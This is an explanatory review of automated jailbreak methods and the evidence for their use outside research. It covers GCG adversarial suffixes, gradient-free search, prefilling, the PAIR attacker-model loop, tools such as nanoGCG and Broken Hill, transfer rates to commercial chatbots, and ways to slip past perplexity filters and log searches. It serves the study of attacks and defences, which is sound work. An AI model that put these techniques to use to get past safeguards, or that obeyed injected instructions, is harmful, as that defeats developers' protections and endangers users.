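# Use of adversarial suffixes and automated jailbreak tools outside research

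## Where the question comes from and what would count as an answer

Automated jailbreak tools are programs that search for inputs that make a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give help its developer trained or set it to refuse. Researchers have published such programs since 2023, along with the strings of odd characters that some of them produce. Criminals, state hackers and hobbyists also bypass the safeguards of language models, but people can often do that with prompts they type themselves, so a news story that hackers "jailbroke a chatbot" doesn't show whether they used software to do it. The evidence on how much people other than researchers use the automated methods is scattered. Before ChatGPT, security specialists had a similar dispute over whether real attackers ever used the mathematical attacks that researchers were publishing by the hundred.

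### Attacking a model, and attacking a network with one

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer trained or set it to refuse. For example, a chatbot might refuse to write a fake bank message that collects passwords, then write it when the same person presents the request as a scene from a novel. This jailbreak is a hand-written prompt because a person composed it in readable language.

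Unlike jailbreaking, prompt injection is an attack on the model's user. The attacker hides instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as a web page or a file, so that the model obeys the attacker instead. For example, a traveller asks an assistant to compare hotels, and one hotel's page contains an instruction to recommend that hotel whatever the price, written in white text on a white background so the traveller won't notice it. Because the instruction asks for nothing dangerous, a model that refuses every harmful request may still follow it.

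What an attacker can do depends on access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, as does anyone who downloads an open model. The weights let the attacker compute gradients, which measure how much a small change to each part of the input would push the model towards or away from a given answer. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's answers, like any customer of a commercial chatbot. Transfer means that an attack found on one model works on another. Someone who finds a string on a downloaded model and pastes it into a commercial chatbot is relying on transfer.

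Attackers can automate jailbreaking in several ways. Some programs search for an adversarial suffix, an often unreadable string that stops a model from refusing a request when added to the end of it. The best known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG, 2023), uses gradients to guide the search. In an attacker-model loop, one language model writes attack prompts and revises them based on the target's replies until one succeeds. Red-teaming toolkits run many known attacks against a model and score the replies. Their makers intend them for red teams, the security term for people who test a system by attacking it with its owner's permission.

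An offensive agent framework is software in which a language model runs hacking tools against networks. The model starts a scanner, reads the output, picks a weak machine and tries a known exploit on it. This differs from a jailbreak because the model is the attacker's instrument rather than the target. Reports often use the same words for both. "AI red teaming" can mean people testing a chatbot or a chatbot testing a company's servers, and "automated AI attack" is just as ambiguous. An attack can involve both, since someone who wants a commercial model to break into a network may first have to get past its refusals. But a single hand-written prompt may be enough for that, with all the automation coming afterwards. An account of an intruder who used a model against a dozen companies is therefore not, by itself, evidence that anyone automated a jailbreak.

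The attack success rate can mean either the share of attempts that work or the share of targets for which at least one attempt works. If an attacker tries a hundred variants on each of fifty forbidden requests, and one variant works for each request, the rate is 1% by attempt and 100% by target.

### The precedent: spam, phishing and a contest

The older dispute was about classifiers, such as malware scanners and spam filters. Researchers had shown that an attacker could make a classifier err by slightly altering its input, often with the help of gradients. They call the altered input an adversarial example. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, a talk he gave while at Microsoft, Anderson (2021) said that more than 2,300 papers had appeared in the six years to February 2021. He contrasted this with a survey in which almost 90% of companies and government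 bodies reported that they were not equipped to protect their models.

He was also one of six people from universities and companies who wrote the paper that gave the dispute its slogan. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues) argued that actual attackers use simple tactics and that practitioners have therefore given little priority to defences against clever ones. The team posted the paper in December 2022 and presented it at a conference in Raleigh, North Carolina, in February 2023. The idea grew out of a seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany, where participants from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess".

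Apruzzese and colleagues began with the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computation. This is weak evidence, because victims seldom learn why a classifier failed. They then obtained data from a deep learning detector that a cybersecurity company used to catch phishing pages, which imitate a known brand's site to collect passwords.

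Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), three of whom were also on the earlier team, describe how a commercial detector of this kind works in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*. The system compares a page with every site of every brand it tracks and treats an identical page as genuine. Otherwise it takes the highest confidence score its models give for any brand. A high score marks the page as phishing, a low score marks it as harmless, and a score in between sends it to a queue where a security operator decides.

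In July 2022 alone, the phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied could not confidently classify about 9,000 samples, which experts had to sort by hand. The vast majority looked unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the detector's failures to natural changes that its developers could not have predicted, which can cause failures without any attack on the model. Two researchers examined 100 of the remaining pages and tried to infer how the phisher had got each one past the detector.

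*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the counts of eleven tactics used on 100 phishing pages. The most common were an altered style of company name (25 pages), a blurry logo (23) and cropping (20). Others included no company name (16), no logo (13), a different logo (12), a stretched logo (11), background patterns (8), a disguised "Log in" (6) and masking (3). The eleven tactics were used 147 times in total, so some phishers combined several. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that these tricks are decades old. When Yuan and colleagues showed pages from this set to American participants, they recognised them as phishing more readily than ordinary phishing pages. A method that computes the smallest sufficient change would presumably have made the changes harder for people to notice.

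The sample, however, contains only pages near the detector's decision boundary. A page that fooled the detector completely would have scored as harmless and never reached the queue, and a very good computed attack might well be among the pages missed this way. Many gradient methods stop as soon as they cross the boundary, so the sample could still include their output, but the missing pages weaken a claim that such attacks were absent. Some later papers describe the 9,000 pages as "evasions" or false negatives, which is a stronger claim than "uncertain". The tactics are also inferences, since, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, only the phisher could confirm why a page looked as it did.

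Facebook's spam detector is another case, and it illustrates the role of the system around the model. The detector has four layers. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the upper layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those in which a program sends many queries and learns from the results. Every layer combines machine learning with other techniques, and deep learning is most useful at the bottom, which few events reach. Spammers get a delayed verdict that reflects several layers together, so they can learn little from it. A spammer who had computed a perfect evasion of the bottom model would still have to get past the layers above it.

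The remaining case is a contest, and its logs give more detail about method. In the anti-phishing track of the 2021 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, entrants had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. CUJO AI, the security firm that ran the track, lists nine entrants over six weeks in the leaderboard of its *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*. Four reached the maximum of 70 points, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The organisers' testers had needed about 5,000. The last-placed entrant sent 110,222 queries, more than anyone would send by hand, and scored 3 points.

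Apruzzese and colleagues looked at when the teams submitted as well as how often. The winners made 320 queries and were the last to submit a solution, while the team that made 608 was the first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. An attack that makes few queries can therefore still take a lot of human time, and Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries, the usual way to measure an attack's effort in research, is an oversimplification. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* names the winners as two employees of Kaspersky, the Russian security company, which described its entry as a chance to step into the attackers' shoes.

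Alongside the cases the authors counted papers. Of 1,549 that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues classed 88 as work on adversarial machine learning. Of those, 78 considered only deep learning, though Facebook's detector mixes it with simpler methods. Just three gave a cost in money, and then only for expenses; none counted human effort. Half released their source code. The terms also wandered. Some authors used "white-box" for an attacker who knows the training data and others for one who does not, while one group's "black-box" attacker owned ready-made models for the same task. (That last attacker, in the usage adopted above, has black-box access and counts on transfer.)

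The count shows that researchers had hardly studied cost, which is what an attacker's choice depends on. It does not show that the research was wrong, and Apruzzese and colleagues explicitly deny that it was. They assume that a real attacker takes the cheapest strategy that reaches the goal. Their poster also reproduces a remark by Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, that computing an adversarial example is cheap and the expensive part is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without obvious marks. This matters for language models because researchers have since published working jailbreak code that anyone can download. If engineering was the main obstacle, criminal use should have risen once others had done much of that work. If use stayed low, something else must explain it.

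The paper's title is a stronger claim than its authors make. On their closing slide, they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Later writers have been less careful. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection systems, still cites the paper for the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker used gradients to evade detection. It adds reasons specific to its field: the attacker cannot see the deployed model's gradients, and nobody designs an intrusion detector for outsiders to query. These are good reasons, but the citation only repeats the 2022 result and is not a new observation.

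A more serious objection is that attackers might automate their search without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) replies to the slogan that an adversary might use fuzzing, which means trying many random changes. The search could work much like GCG, but pick candidate changes at random and keep the best. The blurry logos fit this explanation equally well, since a script that tries fifty degrees of blur and a phisher with an image editor may produce identical pages. The 2022 paper is therefore fairly strong evidence against the use of gradient search, but much weaker evidence against the use of automated search in general. The wider question matters for language models because an attacker-model loop needs no gradients.

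### How much access attackers have

A survey of companies shows the same gap between research and practice. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues questioned 271 practitioners between April and July 2023. They listed what an attacker must know and control to carry out each of the six attacks that researchers had studied most, and asked whether an outsider could get that knowledge and control at the respondent's company.

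Each of the six attacks was possible in at least one case, but research often assumed that attackers had more access than they did in practice. Of the respondents, 75.5% reported that third parties had no access to the model itself, and 7.7% reported that it was public. Outsiders could carry out white-box evasion, which requires both access to the model and a way to submit inputs, in 4.1% of cases. If access to the model was not required, the share rose to 34.6%.

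Research and practice also differed on query limits. Of the eleven papers on black-box evasion that Grosse and colleagues used for comparison, eight described attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range. Companies tended towards the extremes, with 36.5% allowing no queries, about 15% allowing fewer than 100, and about 15% allowing any number. Grosse and colleagues note that a defender with no limit could easily add one.

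The survey responses are self-reports, mostly from Europe and North America, and the questionnaire was not sent to people who worked only with ChatGPT or similar tools. More than half of the respondents described models with between 10 and 1,000 input features, which are very different from chatbots. A public chatbot is among the easier systems to access because it is meant to answer strangers, and a refusal immediately shows the attacker that an attempt has failed. Spammers on Facebook don't get such useful feedback. Attackers can also download the weights of an open model. Lack of access therefore explains a good deal about phishers but rather little about jailbreakers, at least for black-box methods. The survey measures only the opportunity to attack, so other evidence is needed to show whether anyone took it.

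### Grades of evidence, and who stands outside research

Apruzzese and colleagues call their problem a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that nobody can be expected to give, because nobody can show that no attacker anywhere uses a method. One can still ask whether each kind of record would contain traces of the method if people were using it, and the answer varies widely between kinds.

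The best evidence is a logged attack that includes the input as the target received it. Chatbot providers and contest organisers keep such logs, and researchers collect them with honeypots, which are decoy servers left open to record what attackers send. A log shows that somebody attempted an attack and often whether it worked, but the method is harder to identify. An unreadable suffix is easy to recognise, and hundreds of close variants within a minute may also reveal an automated tool, but a fluent prompt from an attacker-model loop can look exactly like one that a person typed. The absence of logged examples is therefore stronger evidence that attackers aren't using suffixes than that they aren't using loops. Logs rarely show who made the attempt, so an academic's test can be mistaken for a crime. They also omit attacks on models that attackers run on their own computers, and outsiders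 see only what the provider decides to publish.

Investigators sometimes recover code, saved prompts or settings from an attacker's machine. These files link a method to a particular attacker, which logs seldom do, and may show how the attacker meant the parts to work together. But the attacker may never have run a copied toolkit, and without its saved output, investigators can't tell whether it worked. One recovered machine also doesn't show how common such tools are, and it probably belonged to a careless attacker, who may not be typical.

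An advertisement for a jailbreak tool is much weaker evidence of use. It shows that a seller expects buyers, and it usually gives a price. The product may not exist, or it may be an ordinary chatbot with a hand-written prompt added, and the buyer cannot easily tell. Sellers also have good reason to call any product "automated" and "unrestricted".

Forum discussion is better in one respect, because people who teach each other a technique, complain about it or ask for help with it have some familiarity with it. A long run of posts can show which methods members think are worth sharing. But members also boast, repeat hearsay and copy from news articles, and the most capable groups may say nothing in public. If a forum full of jailbreak advice never mentions suffixes, that suggests its members do not use them, but it is very weak evidence about whether a state agency does.

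Download counts are the weakest of these kinds of evidence, although they look the most exact. A toolkit's download count reflects some kind of interest, but it includes students, company testers and servers that fetch a fresh copy every time they rebuild a program, and it doesn't show how many of the downloaders are criminals. A low count is also weak evidence that few people use the tool, because a whole group can share one download.

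All this assumes that research can be separated from other use. Researchers attack models to publish or to help developers fix them, while criminals, state hackers and hobbyists want the forbidden output or simply enjoy getting it. Contest players and paid testers fall between these groups. Like real attackers, they choose their own methods and want to win or earn money. But they have permission, so they don't have to fear a closed account or an arrest, and the rules may reward things criminals don't care about, such as using few queries. Many are professionals, as the Kaspersky team was.

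This group is useful because its records are good. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports that 621 registered participants in 224 teams competed for $10,000 and sent 370,724 submissions. That is about 1,650 per team, so it is hard to believe that every team typed each one afresh, but the total doesn't show how many teams used scripts to send prompts and how many used them to write prompts. Such records can help show what capable people choose when automation is allowed and nobody will punish them for it. Finding that they mostly write by hand would weaken the case for widespread automation among criminals, but finding that they automate would not show that criminals do the same.

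## Adversarial suffixes: the 2023 method and the tools that packaged it

The search for adversarial suffixes is the automated jailbreak method most closely related to the gradient attacks that phishers and spammers appear to have ignored. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG, the version most later work builds on, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* and released their code with it.

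### How the search works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A chatbot refuses a request because its training has made the opening of a refusal the most likely continuation. GCG looks for a suffix that makes agreement more likely.

The attacker supplies a request, such as one for a fake bank message that collects passwords, and the opening of a reply that complies, such as "Sure, here is a fake bank message". The search targets only this opening. Zou and colleagues explain that many different replies would do, so no single text is the right target, and that a suffix fitted to one exact answer would not suit other requests. People who write jailbreaks by hand had already noticed that a model whose reply begins with agreement usually goes on to comply, and the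 method relies on this. The opening also repeats the request because, if the target were only "Sure", the search might find a suffix that makes the model drop the request and tell a joke, which gets agreement but nothing forbidden.

In symbols, let *r* be the request, *s* the suffix and *t*₁ to *t*_H the tokens of the opening. GCG looks for the *s* that minimises the loss

$$L(s) = -\log p(t_1,\ldots,t_H \mid r,s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p(t_i \mid r,s,t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})$$

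The loss falls as the opening becomes more probable. If the model assigns the opening a probability of one in a million, the loss is 13.8 (with natural logarithms). At one in two it is 0.69, and at certainty it is zero.

Minimising this is hard because tokens are discrete. Someone attacking an image classifier can make a pixel slightly brighter, but a token can only be swapped for another. The suffixes in the 2023 experiments were 20 tokens long. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrapSuffix* that Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^100 suffixes of that length. About two million suffixes differ from any given one by a single token.

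GCG uses the gradient to choose which single-token swaps to test. For each of the 20 positions in the suffix, the program estimates how far the loss would fall if each token in the vocabulary replaced the current one. It keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each position, which leaves 5,120 possible swaps. The estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a token is a larger one. The program therefore picks 512 of the swaps at random, runs the model on each resulting suffix and computes the true loss. It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and repeats the process from there.

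GCG closely resembles an earlier method, AutoPrompt, which used gradients in the same way but picked one position in advance at each step and tested swaps only there. Zou and colleagues found that this small difference had a large effect. When they tried to make Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, produce exact harmful strings, AutoPrompt succeeded for 25% of the strings and GCG for 88%. On Meta's Llama 2, the figures were 3% and 57%.

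The program can also look for one suffix that works on many requests. It sums the losses for 25 requests, adding each new request only when the suffix already works on the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues used this method to find a suffix for Llama 2 that succeeded on 84% of 100 requests not used in the search. Only one person has to run the search, and anyone else can paste the result. In a log, a pasted suffix would look like an automated attack even though the sender had not used an automated tool.

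### What a run demands of the attacker

With the paper's settings, a run tests 512 candidate suffixes in each of 500 steps, for a total of 256,000 evaluations, and computes one gradient per step. A universal suffix takes more computation because the program tests each candidate on every request included so far. If all 25 requests were included from the start, a run would need 6.4 million evaluations for a single model. Adding the requests gradually lowers that total, and attacking several models at once, as Zou and colleagues did to improve transfer, raises it.

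All these evaluations run on the attacker's own copy of a model, so GCG is a white-box method and needs a graphics processor with enough memory for the model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) gives timings for a similar search. Each run had 800 steps of 256 candidates, or 204,800 evaluations, against an open model with four billion parameters, and took about an hour and a half on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor. At that speed, a run with the 2023 settings would take just under two hours. In the same paper, a search for one string that worked across 18 tasks took almost 22 hours.

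An individual can afford this, since such processors rent for a few dollars an hour. But an attacker who holds a model's weights has less need of a suffix, because they control the whole text that the model continues and can write the agreeable opening directly into the reply. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, call this prefilling and describe it as straightforward for any open model. A suffix is most useful when the attacker can only type a message, as with most commercial chatbots. The attacker has no access to those models' weights to run the search, so the value of GCG to a criminal depends largely on whether suffixes found on other models also work on the target.

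### Transfer to closed models

To test transfer, Zou and colleagues computed suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chatbots, and tried them on the commercial models of the time with 388 forbidden requests. The table shows the share of requests for which the attack worked.

| Target | Request alone | Best short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
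| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request if any of three short suffixes, or all three joined end to end, worked on it. (The paper's running text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, which does not match the column.) For PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues also sampled eight replies each time and counted a success if any one was harmful. An attacker who pasted a single suffix once would succeed less often. Even so, the results for GPT-3.5 were striking. Zou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna and GPT-3.5 may share weaknesses because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's output.

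In the experiment that made GCG famous, success on the commercial models rose during the first half of a run and then fell, apparently because the suffix had become too closely fitted to the open models. An attacker could find the best point to stop only by testing suffixes on the target model. When GPT-3.5 still refused requests, one of the researchers reworded the readable part of each prompt, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and the model then complied with nearly all of them.

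Newer models have generally resisted better, although the figures depend on how hard the researchers tried. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that plain GCG worked on 2% of requests to Llama 3, while a modified version whose loss also targets the internal mechanism behind refusals worked on more than 56%. Suffixes from the modified version worked on 22% of requests to GPT-4o. Success also depends on luck, because suffixes vary in strength. The best of 50 plain GCG suffixes for Llama 2 worked on 92% of requests, and *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) found wide variation among 1,200 suffixes computed on a small Google model. An attacker may therefore have to run many searches and pick out the strongest suffixes.

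In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three open models directly and used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply was harmful. They ran the attack ten times for each request, and the average success rate per attempt was 62.6% on a Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters), 39.9% on a Llama model (1 billion) and 4.0% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B (20 billion). They attribute the decline to model size, but the models come from three companies with different safety training, which could also explain it. The search was also small. It ran for 200 steps with 100 candidates each, or 20,000 evaluations, less than a twelfth of the number used in 2023, so a determined attacker might do considerably better than 4.0%.

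Tan and colleagues' experiments also give a reason to distrust some older success rates. Many studies, including *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A reply can pass that test and still contain nothing harmful. By the same test, Tan and colleagues' success rate on the Qwen model would have been 93.3%.

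The strongest recent results against closed models come from Du and colleagues, who used an attack designed to improve transfer. Suffixes computed on Llama 3 8B worked on 20% of requests to Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11% of requests to GPT-4.1 mini. Suffixes computed on Vicuna-13B, which had worked well as a source in 2023, worked on 1% and 3% respectively, and on 2% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2023 study and this one used different requests and attack code, and probably different versions of GPT-3.5, but the drop is large enough to suggest that Vicuna is no longer very useful as a source.

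Hofer and colleagues tested a harder task, prompt injection, in which the string had to make an AI agent take a particular unauthorised action, such as sending an email. They tried strings that had worked on a small Qwen model, unchanged, on seven other models. Larger Qwen models took the attacker's action in 22% to 36% of attempts, while GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in less than 2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 7.7% of attempts with strings optimised across many tasks.

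Jailbreaking and injection are different enough that these two sets of figures do not conflict. In both, an attacker has a poor chance per attempt against the best-defended commercial models, and a better one when the target belongs to the same family as an open model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that suffixes transferred better from a more strongly guarded Llama model to a less guarded Qwen model than in the other direction. If that holds beyond this pair, an attacker who computes a suffix on a weakly guarded open model and uses it against a strongly guarded commercial one is working in the harder direction. None of these studies tested a commercial chatbot released after 2025.

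### Searching without gradients

An attacker without the model's weights can run much the same search if the provider returns token probabilities with each reply, as some do. Andriushchenko and colleagues used these probabilities in place of gradients. Their program begins with a suffix of 25 tokens, alters a few neighbouring tokens at random and sends the request again. It keeps the change if the probability that the reply will start with "Sure" has risen. They allowed up to 10,000 steps in a run and up to ten runs for each request, though one run was usually enough.

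The researchers report success on all 50 of their test requests for every model they attacked, as judged by GPT-4. The search for a suffix accounts for only part of that success. Each attack began with a long hand-written template, a set of rules that pushes the model to open its reply with agreement. The template alone succeeded on every request with GPT-3.5 Turbo but on none with Llama 2 7B, where adding the search raised the rate to 50%. The rate reached 100% only when the researchers started the search for each difficult request from a suffix that had worked on an easier one. For Claude models, whose token probabilities Anthropic did not disclose, they relied mostly on prefilling, a feature that let customers write the first words of the reply.

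This kind of search also exposes the attacker. A provider can't see GCG running on a private computer and receives nothing until somebody pastes in the result, whereas random search may send it thousands of nearly identical forbidden requests. A provider can also disable an attack by changing its service. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that two earlier black-box attacks depended on a setting in OpenAI's service and stopped working when its behaviour changed.

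Gradients may not help much even when the attacker has them. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GCG's gradient-based shortlist with random choices, about 33% of attempts succeeded, compared with about 25% with gradients. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) also avoids gradients. It uses a beam search, which extends several promising strings at once and drops the weaker ones.

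*FlipJev* (2026) describes a model that an attacker would have a clear reason to attack with automated search. The model, Jev, answers one set question about a text, such as whether a record of an agent's actions is safe. Common hand-written injections, including the kind that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions, changed none of its correct answers in 10,240 paired tests, but a black-box search found suffixes that worked across inputs. Most chatbots are easier to manipulate with hand-written prompts. But companies use narrow models of this type to check messages and agents, and an attacker who had to get past one could not count on such prompts.

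### Filters on improbable text

The oddity of suffixes suggests an obvious defence. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model would be choosing at each step. Ordinary prose scores low and a typical GCG suffix scores very high. A filter of the kind Du and colleagues describe rejects any prompt above a set threshold, without needing to have met that suffix before.

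A filter that averages over the whole prompt can miss a suffix in a long one. Suppose ordinary tokens have an average loss of 3 and suffix tokens an average loss of 10. A request of 20 ordinary tokens followed by 20 suffix tokens has a perplexity of about 665, which any filter would catch. If 380 ordinary tokens come before the same suffix, the perplexity is about 29, compared with 20 for the ordinary text alone. The defender can score the prompt in short stretches instead, but then has to avoid blocking the computer code, part numbers and misspelt words that honest users send.

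An attacker can also search for strings that the filter will accept. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite two methods from 2023 that do this. One combines fragments of sentences, and the other alters GCG to prefer probable text. The resulting strings look more like human writing, so they might also pass for hand-written prompts in a provider's logs.

A log search that checked only the ends of messages could miss even unreadable strings, because they can also go before or around the request. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) tests GCG strings both before and after the request. *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) attacks a model that refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it from left to right, and reports much more success with strings in front. In one of Hofer and colleagues' tests, placing tokens on both sides of the malicious instruction worked in about 14% of attempts, compared with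 about 3% when the same number of tokens all came after it.

Du and colleagues propose making suffixes easier to trace by retraining an open model so that a search on it either stalls or tends to produce strings containing tokens the defender chose beforehand. In their experiments, the average attack success rate fell below 0.01%, and they could trace 87.9% of suffixes on average. If the makers of popular open models adopted this defence, a chatbot company could recognise some of the suffixes computed on them. But attackers could still use the older models, which nobody can recall.

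### The packaged versions

Running the original GCG code took some expertise. Ben Lincoln of the security consultancy Bishop Fox writes that GCG can seem like "an arcane piece of alien technology" to people without much experience of language models, and that the code needed very expensive processors. Two companies released versions that were easier to use in 2024.

Gray Swan, an AI security company whose founders include members of the GCG team, released nanoGCG on 25 July. The company wanted a version that was easy to use and build on, according to its announcement, *nanoGCG* (2024). The package's documentation gives a default of 250 steps with 512 candidates each, or 128,000 evaluations, half the number in the 2023 paper. An optional feature uses a smaller model to discard weak candidates, which makes the search up to 2.9 times faster. The package runs on open models, so attacking a closed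 one still depends on whether suffixes found on an open model also work on it.

Bishop Fox followed in September with *Broken Hill*, a tool Lincoln had written for penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems. In the launch post, he says he wanted to make the attack available to as many people as possible and to run it on consumer graphics cards. He hoped it would become "the sqlmap of LLM testing", after a well-known program that automates attacks on databases.

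Lincoln demonstrated the tool on a training exercise that a colleague had built around an imaginary record shop. Several copies of a small open model checked that each question and answer was about music, while another copy guarded a secret. Broken Hill searched for strings that would extract the secret and for others that would make the checkers approve the conversation. A script then worked through combinations of the best candidates until some succeeded. The search ran on the same open model as the exercise, so Lincoln did not need strings that would transfer from one model to another. He adds that testers can build up a library of strings for clients whose model they cannot download.

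The catalogue page for Bishop Fox's *Broken Hill* recommends it to cybersecurity teams that want to understand and reduce attacks on language models. The trade publication Dark Reading likewise presented it as a tool companies should use on their own AI applications. *nanoGCG-redteam*, a modified copy of nanoGCG, comes closest to what an outside attacker would want. Its listing on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, describes it as a version for red-teaming deployed systems through their external interfaces, and its author disclaims liability for misuse. Some general red-teaming toolkits include suffix attacks as well.

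None of these statements of purpose restricts who can download the software, and the public counts give little information about who does. SourcePulse's 2026 listing, *nanoGCG*, shows 324 stars, which are GitHub users' bookmarks. DepScope's *nanogcg* page shows 240 downloads a week and gives February 2025 as its last update. These numbers are small for a software package and consistent with a specialist research tool, but they don't cover use of the 2023 code or Broken Hill.

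### Claims of use outside the laboratory

Neither this research nor the toolmakers' own publications document a criminal, a state hacker or a hobbyist using a suffix found by automated search against somebody else's system. Zou, Hofer, Du and their colleagues describe laboratory experiments, and Bishop Fox describes a training exercise. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that such attacks have not happened, because people who design search algorithms seldom investigate crimes.

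One document does claim success on real products. *GCG-Class Adversarial Suffix Attacks* (2026), an unsigned primer for security practitioners, lists three patterns from "real engagements" in the first quarter of 2026. In one, a suffix made a customer-support bot send emails it should have refused to send. In another, a suffix computed on an open model's original version also worked on a client's customised version. In the third, the attack arrived in a document the model retrieved, while the client's monitoring inspected only what users typed.

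The account of the customised model is the most plausible because suffixes transfer much better between related models. The support bot account is harder to assess because the primer does not name the model. If it was a leading commercial one, an easy success would be surprising given Hofer and colleagues' results. The primer includes no log, string, client or count of attempts for any of the three accounts.

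To believe these accounts, a reader would need at least the model and its version, the string (which the tester could publish after the client had fixed the fault), and the number of failed attempts. More importantly, the tester would have to send the same request without the suffix, and again with a hand-written prompt, to show that the suffix made the difference. In Hofer and colleagues' simulated workplace chat, a plain, unoptimised instruction made the small Qwen model take the attacker's action in about 25% of attempts. A tester who tried only the suffix could easily credit it with a success that a simple command would have achieved.

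The primer's cost figures are also doubtful. According to the primer, the original attack took about four hours on an Nvidia A100 processor, and the price has fallen from $200 of rented computing to $0.50 of electricity on a home computer. If the $200 covers those four hours, the rate is $50 an hour, far more than cloud companies charge for that processor. The cost has fallen, as Broken Hill's support for consumer graphics cards shows, but the primer exaggerates the drop. It also claims that every red-teamer and every persistent amateur runs the attack at the lower price, but names nobody who does.

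Even a fully documented success in one of these engagements would be a test the client had ordered, not a criminal attack. It would show that a suffix can defeat a deployed product and that some professional testers find the method worth their time.

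## Attacker-model loops and red-teaming toolkits

An attacker-model loop uses a model to read a chatbot's refusal, rephrase the request and try again, as a person would. The loop needs neither the target's weights nor its token probabilities, so it can attack any model that answers messages, and an outside attacker would find it easier to use than GCG. Its prompts are ordinary sentences, so a provider would find them harder to recognise than GCG's.

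### PAIR: attacker, target and judge

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which many later loops build on. An attacker model receives a forbidden request and a long instruction that explains the task and gives examples, then writes a prompt. The target model replies, and a judge model reads the prompt and the reply and decides whether the target has supplied the forbidden content. If so, the program stops and returns the prompt. If not, it adds the prompt, the reply and the verdict to the attacker model's conversation, and the attacker model notes what to improve and writes another prompt.

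The researchers wrote three versions of the attacker model's instruction, based on logical argument, claims of authority and role-play. The loop automates tactics that people already use in hand-written jailbreaks. The attacker model is given the whole history of the attack, but the target receives each prompt as the start of a new conversation, so earlier failed attempts can't influence its answer.

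Chao and colleagues found that many short attempts worked better than a few long ones. They ran 30 conversations with the attacker model at once, each limited to three prompts, so no request could use more than 90 queries. With Mixtral, an open model, as the attacker, PAIR jailbroke Vicuna on 88% of 100 forbidden requests, Gemini Pro on 73%, GPT-3.5 on 51% and GPT-4 on 48%. It succeeded on 4% with Llama 2, 3% with Claude 1 and 0% with Claude 2. Successful attacks averaged 10.0 queries on Vicuna and 23.7 on GPT-4. An attack on Vicuna took about 34 seconds and cost less than three cents.

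Those averages leave out the failures, each of which used the full 90 queries. On GPT-4, the 48 successes took about 1,140 queries and the 52 failures took 4,680, which comes to about 120 queries for every jailbreak obtained. That is still few queries, but it is six times the number in the paper's title.

Chao and colleagues contrast PAIR with GCG, which uses 256,000 queries per request. The comparison shows how much less computing a loop needs, but it is a poor guide to the attacker's exposure, because GCG runs in private while a loop aimed at a commercial chatbot sends every failed attempt to the provider.

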